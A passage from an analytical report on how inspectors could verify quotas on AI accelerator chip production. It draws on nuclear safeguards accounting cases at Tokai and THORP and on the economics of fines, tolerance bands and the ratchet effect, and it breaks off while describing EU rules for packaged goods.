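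The goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity have changed more. The 1981 column below comes from *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981), a study of uranium fuel plants. The other two columns come from the IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries.

| | 1981 | 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About a year | One month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is still in spent fuel, one year for low-enriched uranium | Targets for each country |
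| Detection probability | 95% | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") | 90%, 50% or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% or less | 1%, for example |

The 2001 time limits roughly matched the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which the agency estimated at one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The detection probabilities in the last two columns determine how many items inspectors sample, and do not guarantee the same chance of detection across a whole plant.

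The shift towards fewer false alarms protects honest operators but makes missing material somewhat harder to detect. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, had argued for the opposite approach. He thought that people who tolerate false alarms at airport security would accept them at plutonium plants too.

### Miller's argument

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in a 1990 paper, published by the Washington campaign group the Nuclear Control Institute, that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder. According to Lyman, his example was Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to extract the plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One significant quantity was about 0.1 per cent of the plutonium passing through the plant in a year, while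 measurement errors were about 1 per cent.

In round numbers, a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with 1 per cent uncertainty has a σ of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. By the detection formula of the previous section, one test a year with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a loss of 8 kg about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. A loss would have to reach 3.29 × 80, or 263 kg, to be detected 95 per cent of the time. Miller's figure was 246 kg because he assumed a slightly smaller flow. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the 263 kg rises to 318 kg. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03 per cent.

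Carelessness is not the cause. Reardon and colleagues modelled three uranium fuel plants that all measure equally well, to about 0.3 per cent of their yearly flow. Their fuel is 3 per cent uranium-235, so 2,500 kg of it amounts to one significant quantity.

| Plant | σ of the yearly balance | One significant quantity | Chance of detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel, 200 tonnes a year | 596 kg | 2,500 kg | 99% |
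| Uranium fuel, 400 tonnes a year | 1,189 kg | 2,500 kg | 68% |
| Uranium fuel, 600 tonnes a year | 1,781 kg | 2,500 kg | 40% |
| Plutonium, 8 tonnes a year | 80 kg | 8 kg | 6% |

*Chances calculated for one test a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.*

The detection goal is a fixed number of kilograms, but measurement error grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA had in effect conceded this problem. According to Lyman, it used to apply a looser "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurement could detect, but left the term out of its revised criteria in 1991. Some people saw the omission as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid how weak the method was.

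Miller's calculation covers only accounting. It implies that the books might not show a loss of 246 kg of plutonium, but not that someone could carry that much past guards and cameras.

### The Tokai fuel plant

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was staying in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle it. PNC and Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its readings were uncertain by about 15 per cent.

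By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is 10 kg, so even if all 69 kg seemed to be in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and analyse the powder directly. PNC resisted, and the dispute became public only when the Nuclear Control Institute disclosed it in 1994. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium was dust in 17 gloveboxes. According to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a PNC spokesman said the company had never expected so much to stick.

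PNC shut the plant, recovered the powder and installed new gloveboxes and better instruments, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, eight years after the plant opened and more than two years after the story became public, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity.

### The Tokai reprocessing plant

A second plant at Tokai has reprocessed spent fuel since 1977. In January 2003, Japan's government disclosed that the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than expected over its lifetime, or 3 per cent of the total. The shortfall was technically a "shipper/receiver difference" rather than MUF. It was the gap between the amount power stations had calculated by computer and the amount the plant measured after dissolving the fuel.

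In April the government cut the figure to 59 kg. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by the science ministry (MEXT), accounts for the other 147 kg. The largest part, 106 kg, had gone into the liquid-waste tanks with water used to wash filters, bypassing the measuring tank. Another 29 kg had decayed in storage before 1994, when the plant began to subtract such losses. A new detector measured a further 12 kg on the discarded metal tubes that had held the fuel. The ministry judged the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, to be reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry blamed a computational error, which does not adequately describe plutonium that had gone into waste tanks.

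Inspectors had found the main cause years earlier. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random, and in 1998 the agency told Japan that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The correction took another five years, which the ministry admitted was too long. The IAEA concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium. It also relied on seals, cameras and inspections, because the accounting records alone could not have supported that conclusion.

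Lyman doubts that anyone could know the three corrections so precisely, since plutonium in waste and on metal tubes is hard to measure. The decay correction is probably the most reliable, although it also depends on the composition of the original fuel.

### The leak at THORP

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, lost far more material in far less time. A feed pipe to one of its two measuring tanks broke and leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, nobody noticed the loss for eight months. The plant's safeguards staff spotted an odd shipper/receiver difference in March 2005 and took another month to establish that there was a leak.

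The case comes close to a controlled trial because the loss was large, nobody was hiding it, and it happened at the point where the plant measured its incoming plutonium. The loss averaged about 24 kg a month, or three significant quantities. The European inspectors from Euratom aimed to detect a loss of one significant quantity within a month, but Lyman found no sign that they noticed before the operator did. In 2001, Euratom officials and the operator, BNFL, had jointly described the plant's near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". In February 2005, with the leak still undiscovered, an audit put Sellafield's plutonium MUF at 29.6 kg, and BNFL called THORP's accounting systems the most advanced in the world.

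Accounting gave the first warning, ahead of the leak alarms, several of which were broken. BNFL's review praised the safeguards staff but said that the system was never meant to track material in near real time. It recommended a new tracking system to quickly detect a leak or misdirected material.

### Remedies, and replies to Miller

Miller had named three improvements that could change his conclusion: more frequent accounts, smaller measurement errors, and better measurement of waste.

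Frequent accounts help because less material passes through the plant between balances. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year processes about 154 kg a week. A 1 per cent measurement error on that is 1.5 kg, so a weekly balance could detect a loss of about 5 kg. But this leaves out the plutonium still inside the plant, which staff also have to measure each time. Emptying and cleaning a large plant to take stock takes about a week, so operators can't do it weekly. Near-real-time accounting instead uses instruments to estimate the contents of tanks and columns while the plant runs.

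Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, estimated what this would achieve at a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina. They calculated the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium within one accounting period, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate:

| Part of the plant | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
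| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 82% | 25% | 20% |
| Plutonium store holding 9.9 tonnes | 26% | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| Plutonium store holding 1 tonne | 99% | 90% | 26% | 15% |

Weekly accounts greatly improve the odds of detecting theft from the separation area. They do little for a full store, where the uncertainty comes from the stock itself and keeping less plutonium works better. This all assumes that the thief takes the 8 kg within one accounting period. Extra balances do not raise the guaranteed chance of detecting slow theft, as the previous section explained. Hakkila and colleagues accepted that slow diversion from the separation area and the store remained an unsolved problem.

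It is harder to tell whether measurement has improved. Lyman noted that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing was 1 per cent in 2001, the same as in 1990, and took this as a sign of little progress. The figure is still 1 per cent in the 2022 glossary, but the agency set it in the 1970s, so it is weak evidence about today's instruments. Waste and scrap have been hard to measure. Tokai also held scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and instruments could measure the dirtiest of it only to within 10 to 50 per cent, while the international standard was 4 per cent. In 1998 the operator agreed to spend five years making the scrap uniform enough to measure.

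The other remedy is to watch the material instead of measuring it again. The IAEA calls this containment and surveillance. It relies on the walls and containers around the material, seals that show whether anyone has opened them, cameras, and radiation monitors at the exits. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they need not measure it again while the seal is intact. In the Barnwell study, simulated monitors on the openings of the chopping area had a better than 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm at the loss of 8 kg, even if the theft took a year. At the plutonium store, the chance fell from over 95 per cent for a theft within 10 days to 19 per cent for one spread over 360 days. The assumed false-alarm rates amount to about seven a year for the chopping area and four for the store.

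Hakkila and colleagues combined the two approaches in one formula, here in simpler letters:

A = 1 − (1 − a·b)(1 − c·d)(1 − e)

A is the overall chance of detection, a is the chance that accounting detects the loss, and c is the chance that surveillance does. The factors b and d show how trustworthy the accounting and surveillance data are, and e covers the inspectors' other activities. With the invented values a = 0.2, b = 0.9, c = 0.95, d = 0.8 and e = 0, the overall chance is 80 per cent. If the operator can tamper with the cameras and d falls to 0.3, the chance drops to 41 per cent. The formula assumes that the measures work independently, and Hakkila and colleagues thought that nobody could yet put reliable numbers into it.

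Surveillance cannot replace accounting, because a broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that anyone took material. The IAEA responds to such cases by measuring the material again, but this does not settle the question at a plant where measurement is poor.

J. E. Lovett, a former IAEA official, took a more optimistic view than Miller at a physicists' meeting in March 1990, in a paper that Physics and Society (1990) printed as "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective". In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of the US Congress whose panel included Miller, left the question open. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* quotes the agency's finding that the IAEA had never considered that it might be unable to safeguard large plants, but had not shown that it could.

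Lyman concluded in 2005 that Miller still had the stronger argument. Rokkasho's safeguards were the most advanced in existence, yet he had seen no report claiming that they would meet the detection goals. Their designers had credited their success mainly to open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. Lyman replied that inspectors most need the system to work where cooperation is missing. The three cases at Tokai and THORP cannot settle the dispute. As far as anyone knows, all had innocent explanations, so they show how accounting handles honest errors rather than deception.

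### From plutonium to chips

Finished accelerators are far easier to check than plutonium because they can be counted individually. The IAEA calculates how many items to check with a rearranged form of the formula that gave the chance of finding good dies among a fab's rejects. Suppose that 100 of a country's 100,000 registered accelerators have disappeared, the same share as 8 kg in 8 tonnes. If inspectors pick about 2,300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The yearly plutonium balance had a 6 per cent chance of detecting the loss. An owner could still borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit, as operators can with nuclear material. Inspectors would therefore need to visit several sites at once, which the IAEA already does.

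The sample does not cover chips that the fab never registered. The closest precedent for these is the Tokai reprocessing plant, where a computer forecast replaced a count, as a yield forecast would at a fab. Inspectors explained most of the missing 206 kg of plutonium by looking in places the plant's records had left out, mainly the waste. Better forecasts of the plutonium in spent fuel would not have found it. This suggests retesting a fab's rejected dies before refining the yield model, especially since dies are easier to examine than radioactive sludge.

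Miller's problem of scale also applies to chip fabs. If a fab's yield forecast has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, that equals 1,000 accelerators at a fab making 100,000 a year and 10,000 at one making a million. A yearly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would almost certainly detect 10,000 hidden accelerators at the smaller fab, but would have only a 26 per cent chance of detecting them at the larger one. A tolerance set as a percentage would therefore let the biggest fabs hide the most chips.

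Slow diversion accumulates less value with chips than with plutonium, because chips lose their value over time. Plutonium stolen in 1977 would still be usable in a bomb today, so a thief who takes 2 kg a year has a significant quantity after four years. If an accelerator's worth halves every two years (an assumption), a fab that diverts 2,000 a year will never have a hidden stock worth more than about 6,800 new ones.

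The same decay makes late detection nearly useless, because the owner of the hidden chips will already have used them. The discrepancy at the Tokai fuel plant took eight years to clear up, which is longer than the useful life of an accelerator. The IAEA's old method was to match the deadline to the time needed for misuse. For chips, this would mean short deadlines for finished accelerators, which can start work within days of installation, and longer ones for bare dies, which still need memory and packaging. A quota would also need a deadline for fabs to explain discrepancies. Lyman complains that the IAEA was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, and that some of them stood for decades.

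## Economic theory of penalties when honest producers can exceed a limit by accident

A discrepancy in a fab's accounts changes the fab's behaviour only if a penalty may follow. Economists developed the theory of penalties under uncertainty for cases such as tax evasion, pollution and negligence. The fab examples below apply their results to invented numbers. Overruns are again in units of σ, and money is in units of gσ, where g is what one extra accelerator is worth to the fab. If g is $20,000 and σ is 1,000 accelerators, gσ is $20 million.

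### The deterrence gap

An honest fab sometimes pays a fine too, so a fab tempted to cheat should compare the two risks. Cheating pays if

gain > (P₁ − P₀) × F

where F is the fine, P₁ is the chance of paying it after cheating, and P₀ is the chance of paying it while honest. The difference P₁ − P₀ is the deterrence gap. A fab that expects a fine whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, write the gap between a guilty and an innocent party's chance of punishment as (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)p. Here p is the chance that the authorities take up a case, ε₁ the chance that they then clear a guilty party, and ε₂ the chance that they punish an innocent one. A ten-point rise in either error rate therefore narrows the gap by the same amount. Polinsky and Shavell credit Ivan Png's 1986 article on judicial error with the point that wrongful fines weaken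 deterrence.

The table applies the gap to a fab that must choose between honesty and an overrun of 2σ.

| Alarm limit | Honest fab pays | Fab 2σ over pays | Gap | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 31% | 93% | 62% | 3.2gσ |
| 1σ | 16% | 84% | 68% | 2.9gσ |
| 1.645σ | 5% | 64% | 59% | 3.4gσ |
| 3.09σ | 0.1% | 14% | 14% | 14.6gσ |

Lowering the limit from 1σ to 0.5σ catches more cheats but deters them less, because it raises the chance of fining an honest fab by more than the chance of fining a cheat. An inspectorate that wanted only the widest gap between those two chances would choose 1σ and fine about one honest fab in six each year. It can fine far fewer by raising both the limit and the fine. At 3.09σ the fine has to be five times as large to deter equally well, but an honest fab pays it on average once in a thousand years, and its average payment falls from 0.46gσ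 a year to 0.015gσ.

That is a version of an old argument for rare but heavy fines. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance, and costs less to enforce. They add that the argument weakens if people dislike risk. Law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, so sparing them the risk of a huge wrongful fine can justify a much lower one.

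Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how wrongful fines and wrongful escapes affect theft. Students in Milan could take €10 from another player at the risk of a €10 fine. When all thieves and no honest players were fined, 29 per cent took the money. That rose to 81 per cent when half the thieves escaped, and to 86.5 per cent when every thief and half the honest players were fined. In a second study with 144 new participants, 92 per cent stole under wrongful fines and 75 per cent under wrongful escapes. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion, since a wrongly fined player could end up with nothing. Students playing for €10 are weak evidence of how a chipmaker would behave, but a firm that could lose its licence may be just as averse to risk.

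The inequality assumes that whoever decides to cheat also bears the fine. A government that owns a fab would be paying the fine to itself. A private firm may not be able to pay a fine of several billion dollars, and a plant manager whose bonus depends on output may care little about what the firm pays. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that prison sentences for individuals may be worthwhile where a firm cannot control its staff with its own threats.

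### A step fine and the best overrun

A fab also chooses how far to exceed its quota. Suppose the inspectorate charges a step fine F when the measured excess passes a threshold T, and the fab plans an overrun of e. The measured excess then varies around e with standard deviation σ, so the fab expects to gain

g·e − F·Φ((e − T)/σ)

One more chip earns g and raises the expected fine by (F/σ)·φ((T − e)/σ), where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The fab keeps adding chips until the two are equal:

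g = (F/σ)·φ((T − e)/σ)

Two values of e satisfy this, one on each side of T. The one above T is a trough, where a fab would gain by moving either way. The one below is the best overrun, and solving for it gives

e = T − σ√(2 ln(0.4F/(gσ)))

If F is less than about 2.5gσ, there is no solution, because an extra chip is always worth more than the extra risk.

| Fine | Distance of best overrun below T | Best overrun if T = 3σ | Chance of paying in a year |
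|---|---|---|---|
| 5gσ | 1.2σ | 1.8σ | 12% |
| 10gσ | 1.7σ | 1.3σ | 4.8% |
| 100gσ | 2.7σ | 0.3σ | 0.3% |
| 1,000gσ | 3.5σ | −0.5σ | 0.03% |

A tolerance band therefore gives a fab reason to plan output above the quota, up to a point somewhat inside the band. A fab with a σ of 1,000 accelerators, a band of 3,000 and a fine equal to the gain from 10,000 extra accelerators would plan to make about 1,340 extra every year and would pay the fine about once in 21 years. Widening the band by 1,000 would raise the planned overrun by 1,000. Raising the fine tenfold, from 10gσ to 100gσ, would reduce the planned overrun by only about 1σ.

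Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that, in general, a firm that can do more or less of a harmful activity stops where its marginal gain equals the fixed fine times the marginal rise in the chance of paying it. To get the conduct it wants, an authority should therefore set the fine at the marginal harm divided by the marginal probability of punishment, instead of following the traditional recipe of dividing total harm by total probability. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, also concludes that the traditional recipe generally does not give the best penalty if better conduct lowers the chance of punishment.

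To make a fab aim exactly at its quota, the fine has to be gσ/φ(T/σ). That is 9.7gσ for a band of 1.645σ, 18.5gσ for 2σ and 226gσ for 3σ. The average yearly payment by a fab that aims at the quota falls slowly as the band widens, from 0.49gσ to 0.42gσ to 0.30gσ. If σ is 1,000 chips and each chip is worth $20,000, the fine for the 3σ band would be $4.5 billion, which few inspectorates could collect on statistical evidence alone.

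These results assume that the fab fixes its plan before it knows its yield, but a real fab sees its yield during the year and can adjust its wafer starts. If only 0.2σ of the year's excess is still unpredictable when it makes its last adjustment, a fine of 10gσ with a 3σ band would lead it to finish about 2.5σ over the quota, nearly twice the overrun in the table. A step fine also does not grow with the size of the overrun. With the same fine and band, a planned overrun of more than about 11σ is therefore more profitable than a planned overrun of 1.3σ, even though the fab is certain to pay the fine.

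### Charges that grow with the excess

A proportional charge is r for every chip of measured excess. A fab aiming exactly at its quota exceeds it in half of all years. If shortfalls count as zero, the excess averages about 0.4σ, so the honest fab pays about 0.4rσ a year.

To make a fab aim at the quota, r has to be 2g, because an extra chip adds to the charge only in years when the fab is already over the quota, which is half of them. Calfee and Craswell derive the general rule that if a penalty starts at zero and rises with the harm, the authority should divide it by the probability of liability. With r = 1.25g the fab would aim 0.84σ over the quota, and with r = 10g it would aim 1.3σ under. If r is below g, the fab would make as many chips as it could.

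At a charge of 2g per excess chip, the honest fab pays 0.8gσ a year on average, nearly twice as much as under a step fine with a 2σ band. But no overrun of any size is profitable, and the right rate doesn't depend on σ as long as luck is symmetric. Inspectors will know σ poorly in the first years of a quota, and an error in σ would make a step fine much too weak or too harsh. A tolerance band removes most of this advantage. With a free band of 2σ, the charge on each chip beyond the band would have to be 44g to hold a fab at its quota.

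Calfee and Craswell also consider paying firms that stay below the limit at the same rate that others pay for exceeding it. Good and bad years then cancel out, so luck costs an honest firm nothing on average. They thought the main drawback was having to bring every firm to court, whether or not it had broken the rule. That matters little here, because inspectors would be auditing every fab anyway. But any charge on declared excess gives fabs a reason to hide good dies, and a refund would give fabs under their quota the same reason.

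Polinsky and Shavell explain why a penalty should rise with the size of an offence, an idea economists call marginal deterrence. If the fine is $100 for dumping one gallon of waste and $500 for five, a polluter who will dump some anyway still has a reason to dump less. For a quota, the inspectorate could charge a fixed penalty of 17.7gσ once output passes a 2σ threshold, plus 2g for each chip beyond it. The fixed penalty keeps a fab at its quota, and the charge per chip makes very large overruns unprofitable.

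A penalty can also rise with repetition. Suppose that honest fabs set off an alarm in 5 per cent of years and fabs that overrun by 1σ do so in 26 per cent. If the heavy fine applies only after two alarms in three years, the honest fab's risk over three years is 0.7 per cent and the overrunning fab's is 17 per cent. Requiring a second alarm therefore raises the ratio between their risks from about 5 to 23. Polinsky and Shavell give another reason for punishing repeat offenders more: being fined for one violation also raises the fine for the next, which further discourages the first.

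This calculation assumes that alarms in different years are independent. An honest fab whose yield stayed above forecast for three years would set off repeated alarms. A company with several fabs could also use each fab's unpenalized alarm in a different year, unless inspectors kept a single record for the whole company. And if the first alarm had no consequence, a fab could make one large overrun every three years without penalty. At a minimum, the fab should lose the surplus at the first alarm, either by having the chips sealed or by having them deducted from its next quota. Losing the surplus lowers g, which lowers every fine above in proportion.

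An honest fab often knows before an inspector does that it will exceed its quota. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a reduced fine for people who report themselves, set just below what they would otherwise expect to pay. With a $1,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $100, so a charge of $95 would lead people to report themselves and leave deterrence almost unchanged. A fab whose yield jumped could report it, seal the surplus dies and pay a small fixed charge.

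The inspectorate could also penalise wafer starts. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish fines for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a weak tank, from fines for the harm, such as a spill. Fines for the act can be smaller and depend less on chance. They would suit wafer starts, which a fab fully controls, but would not apply to a fab that starts the permitted number of wafers and reports good dies as scrap.

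### Overcautious fabs and the value of measurement

Uncertainty can also make an honest firm too careful. Calfee and Craswell find two opposing effects when a firm does not know exactly where a court will draw the line. The chance of escaping punishment encourages the firm to do more harm, but extra care lowers its chance of paying at all, which encourages it to do less. If the penalty jumps to a large sum at the line, either effect can be stronger, even if errors are equally likely in both directions. If the penalty starts at zero and rises with the damage beyond the line, the firm will do too much harm unless the authority multiplies the penalty.

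The formula for the best overrun also puts the target below the quota when the fine is large and the band is small. With no band and a fine of 100gσ, a fab would aim 2.7σ below its quota. The scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues has no tolerance band, so an honest fab might leave several per cent of its quota unused. Some supporters of a cap would not mind the lost output, but the firms and their customers would, and governments that depend on chip production may be slower to agree to a quota that in practice holds output below its stated limit.

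Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that more uncertainty may change a firm's conduct only slightly and still cost it a good deal. Suppose a fab has a 2σ band and faces the fine of 18.5gσ that keeps it aiming at its quota. If random variation increases by 10 per cent and the inspectorate changes nothing, the fab aims about 0.15σ lower, but its yearly loss rises by almost half, from 0.42gσ to 0.62gσ. Baker and Raskolnikov suggest that the cost of uncertainty is one reason large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A chipmaker might prefer a slightly lower quota with a published band and σ to a higher one that left both to an inspector's judgement.

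Better measurement reduces both kinds of error. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies why greater accuracy has social value and how it affects the best fine. Its effect on a fab's overrun depends on whether inspectors also narrow the band. In the earlier example, σ was 1,000, the band was 3,000 and the fine was worth 10,000 chips. Halving σ without changing the band would raise the fab's best overrun from 1,340 to 1,980, because the fab could safely aim closer to the edge of the band. If the inspectors also halved the band, the fab's best overrun would fall to 480.

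An audit that halved σ would also save an honest fab money. With a 2σ band, a fine set to hold the fab at its quota and chips worth $20,000 each, its average fines would fall from $8.4 million a year to $4.2 million. It should therefore agree to any such audit that costs it less than $4.2 million a year. Society would benefit from fewer overruns, less idle capacity at honest fabs and a lower risk of ruinous mistakes, but not from the lower fines themselves, since a fine only moves money from one party to another.

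Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that measuring harm more precisely does not change the behaviour of people who could not have known the harm when they acted. If a fab decides in March how many wafers to start, an exact measurement in December of how lucky its yield was cannot change that decision. A sealed copy of its March yield forecast would be more useful, because it would show whether the fab already knew that it was starting too many.

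### Judging the record instead of the year

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, studies offences that may be accidental, such as leaving a source of income off a tax return. The authority can see that the offence happened but not whether it was deliberate. If the situation arises only once, the authority must either punish the innocent or let people offend on purpose. When it arises repeatedly, the authority can be lenient with anyone who has a reasonable record.

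Suppose that an honest person offends by accident in a share α of periods. After t periods, Rubinstein's authority punishes a new offence only if the share of past periods with an offence exceeds α + αₜ, where

αₜ = √(2kα(1 − α) ln(ln t) / t), with k > 1

This margin shrinks just slowly enough that, with probability 1, honest people's records eventually stay inside it for good, so they face only a finite number of punishments. Anyone who deliberately keeps offending ends up outside it. Rubinstein notes that a margin that never shrank would let people offend by, say, half the margin almost unpunished, which amounts to shaving. With no margin at all, honest people would be punished again and again for ever.

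The margin takes a long time to become small enough to be useful. With α = 5 per cent and k close to 1, it is 8.5 percentage points after 12 periods, 3.8 after 100 and 1.4 after 1,000. If the periods are months, 100 periods last more than eight years, which is longer than the useful life of a chip. The proof assumes that players care only about their long-run average, so an overrun in the first ten years does not affect their payoff. It also assumes that periods are independent, but a fab's yield stays high or low for months at a time. Finally, it assumes that the authority knows α, the true accident rate, which is one of the main things an inspectorate would not know.

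Roy Radner's model is closer to an ordinary contract. An owner pays an agent whose effort the owner can't see, and the result depends on both effort and luck. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner 1981) covers a relationship with a long but finite number of periods. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner 1985) covers one that can go on indefinitely between people who value the present above the future. The owner adds up results over a review phase. If the total is satisfactory, a new review starts. If it is not, both sides act in their short-term interest for a penalty phase before a new review starts. The agent deters the owner from cutting a review short by threatening to do the same, so the arrangement needs no court. That would suit a treaty between two powers with no authority above them.

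Luck matters less in longer reviews. The next table assumes that a fab decides whether to shave 0.5 monthly σ every month, and that the inspectorate runs one test per review with a 5 per cent false-accusation rate. The columns give the smallest fine that deters shaving, divided by the length of the review in years.

| Length of review | Fine per year, independent months | Fine per year, a quarter of the monthly variance shared |
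|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79gσ | 79gσ |
| 1 year | 12gσ | 34gσ |
| 2 years | 8gσ | 31gσ |
| 3 years | 7gσ | 30gσ |

*σ is the monthly value.*

When yield variation is independent from month to month, as Radner's model assumes, yearly reviews require less than a sixth of the fines that monthly reviews do, and an honest fab's average payment falls in proportion. If part of the variation is the same every month, extending the review period beyond a year brings almost no further benefit, for the reason given in the section on statistical theory.

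Delay also weakens the threat. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a fine at the end of a three-year review has to be about 15 per cent larger to compensate, which a fine schedule could allow for. But a government that wanted the chips for one training run might not care about a penalty three years away. Radner also points out that an agent with excellent results could "coast" until the end of the review. Likewise, a fab that had underproduced for ten months could exceed its quota slightly in the last two. This is one argument for the CUSUM chart, which gives no credit for low months.

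Inspectors could try to prevent coasting by keeping the running score secret. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that review strategies based on this private information bring only small gains under a technical condition on the signals. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, shows that an owner in Radner's setting without discounting can do almost as well with a weighted sum of past results and a single threshold as with a more complex rule. A running total with one limit is a rule of this simple kind.

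*Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (Green and Porter, 1982 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1984) models a cartel whose members are both the potential offenders and the enforcers. They agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which may fall because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. They also agree that if the price drops below a trigger level, everyone will produce freely for a set time and then cooperate again. When the scheme works, nobody cheats, and weak demand sets off every price war. The members still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

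Two governments with a quota treaty but no trusted inspectorate could end up with the same arrangement, each suspending the limits when the other's output looked too high. If q is the chance of a false trigger in a year of cooperation and each suspension lasts L years, the limits are suspended for a share qL/(1 + qL) of the time. With ten honest fabs, one-year suspensions and a 5 per cent chance a year of each fab being falsely accused, that share is 29 per cent. If the chance for each fab is 0.1 per cent, the share is 1 per cent.

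The comparison with a cartel fails in two ways. Inspectors can count each fab's output and question the one that went over, so they don't need to punish everybody. Also, a price war has few lasting effects, whereas chips made while the quotas are suspended stay in use for years. A government that wanted to build up its stock would welcome a suspension and might try to provoke one.

### The ratchet problem

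Any rule that uses a fab's own reports to set its next limit gives the fab a reason to understate its performance. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target received a higher one the following year. Under a chip quota, a fab would do this by keeping its reported yield low.

Suppose the inspectorate limits wafer starts and recalculates the allowance each year from the reported yield. If the hypothetical fab with a quota of 100,000 honestly reported its 63 per cent yield, its next allowance would fall from 2,778 wafers to 2,646. By reporting 60 per cent, it keeps the 132 wafers and the good dies on them every year.

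How much it gains depends on how quickly the inspectors update. Say they move their forecast a share λ of the way towards each year's reported yield, and the fab values next year's chips at a fraction δ of this year's. Reporting one good die fewer today then gives the fab

λδ / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

extra dies in later years. With δ = 0.9, this is 0.90 if the inspectors adopt each new figure in full, 0.82 if they move halfway and 0.64 if they move a fifth of the way. All three are below one, so a fab would not destroy good dies to keep its reported yield low. But a fab that hides a die keeps it and gets up to 0.9 of another, which nearly doubles the reward for cheating. The expected fine for under-reporting has to cover both.

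A fab has a similar incentive to make its output look erratic if the width of its tolerance band depends on how erratic its past output was. In both cases honest fabs suffer too, because inspectors who suspect under-reporting may assume that every low reported yield is false.

The inspectorate could fix a schedule of expected yields several years in advance. Nothing the fab reported would then affect its allowance, and it would keep the full benefit of any improvement. But a fixed schedule can be far off for a young process, because it is hard to forecast how fast its yields will improve. Inspectors who saw reported yields rising further above the schedule would also be under pressure to tighten it early, and a fab that expected this would under-report its yields from the start.

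Inspectors could more safely base the yield forecast on evidence the fab does not control, such as retested scrap or the yields of other companies' fabs running similar processes. They could also compare a fab's reports with what its owner tells customers and investors. TSMC and Intel advertise rising yields to both, so a much lower figure in a declaration to inspectors would need explaining. A quota on finished accelerators avoids the ratchet in the limit itself, because the limit doesn't depend on yield. The ratchet returns if inspectors use reported yields to estimate how many good dies a fab should have had.

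## Field studies of limits that carry a tolerance

Like chip makers, food packers, fishing crews and sewage works cannot hit a prescribed quantity exactly, and regulators have decades of experience deciding how much error to allow. None of their rules concerns chips. Researchers have measured how people responded to some of these rules, but for others only the design of the rule is informative.

### Packaged goods: an average as well as a floor

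A machine that fills bags with 500 g of rice puts slightly more or less into each one. The EU's *Council Directive of 20 January 1976* (1976) covers packs of 5 g to 10 kg that carry a small "e", the packer's guarantee that the contents meet the rules. It sets three conditions:

1. The packs in a batch must contain at least the stated quantity on average.
2. Only a few packs may fall short by more than a "tolerable negative error", which is 15 g for a 500 g pack.
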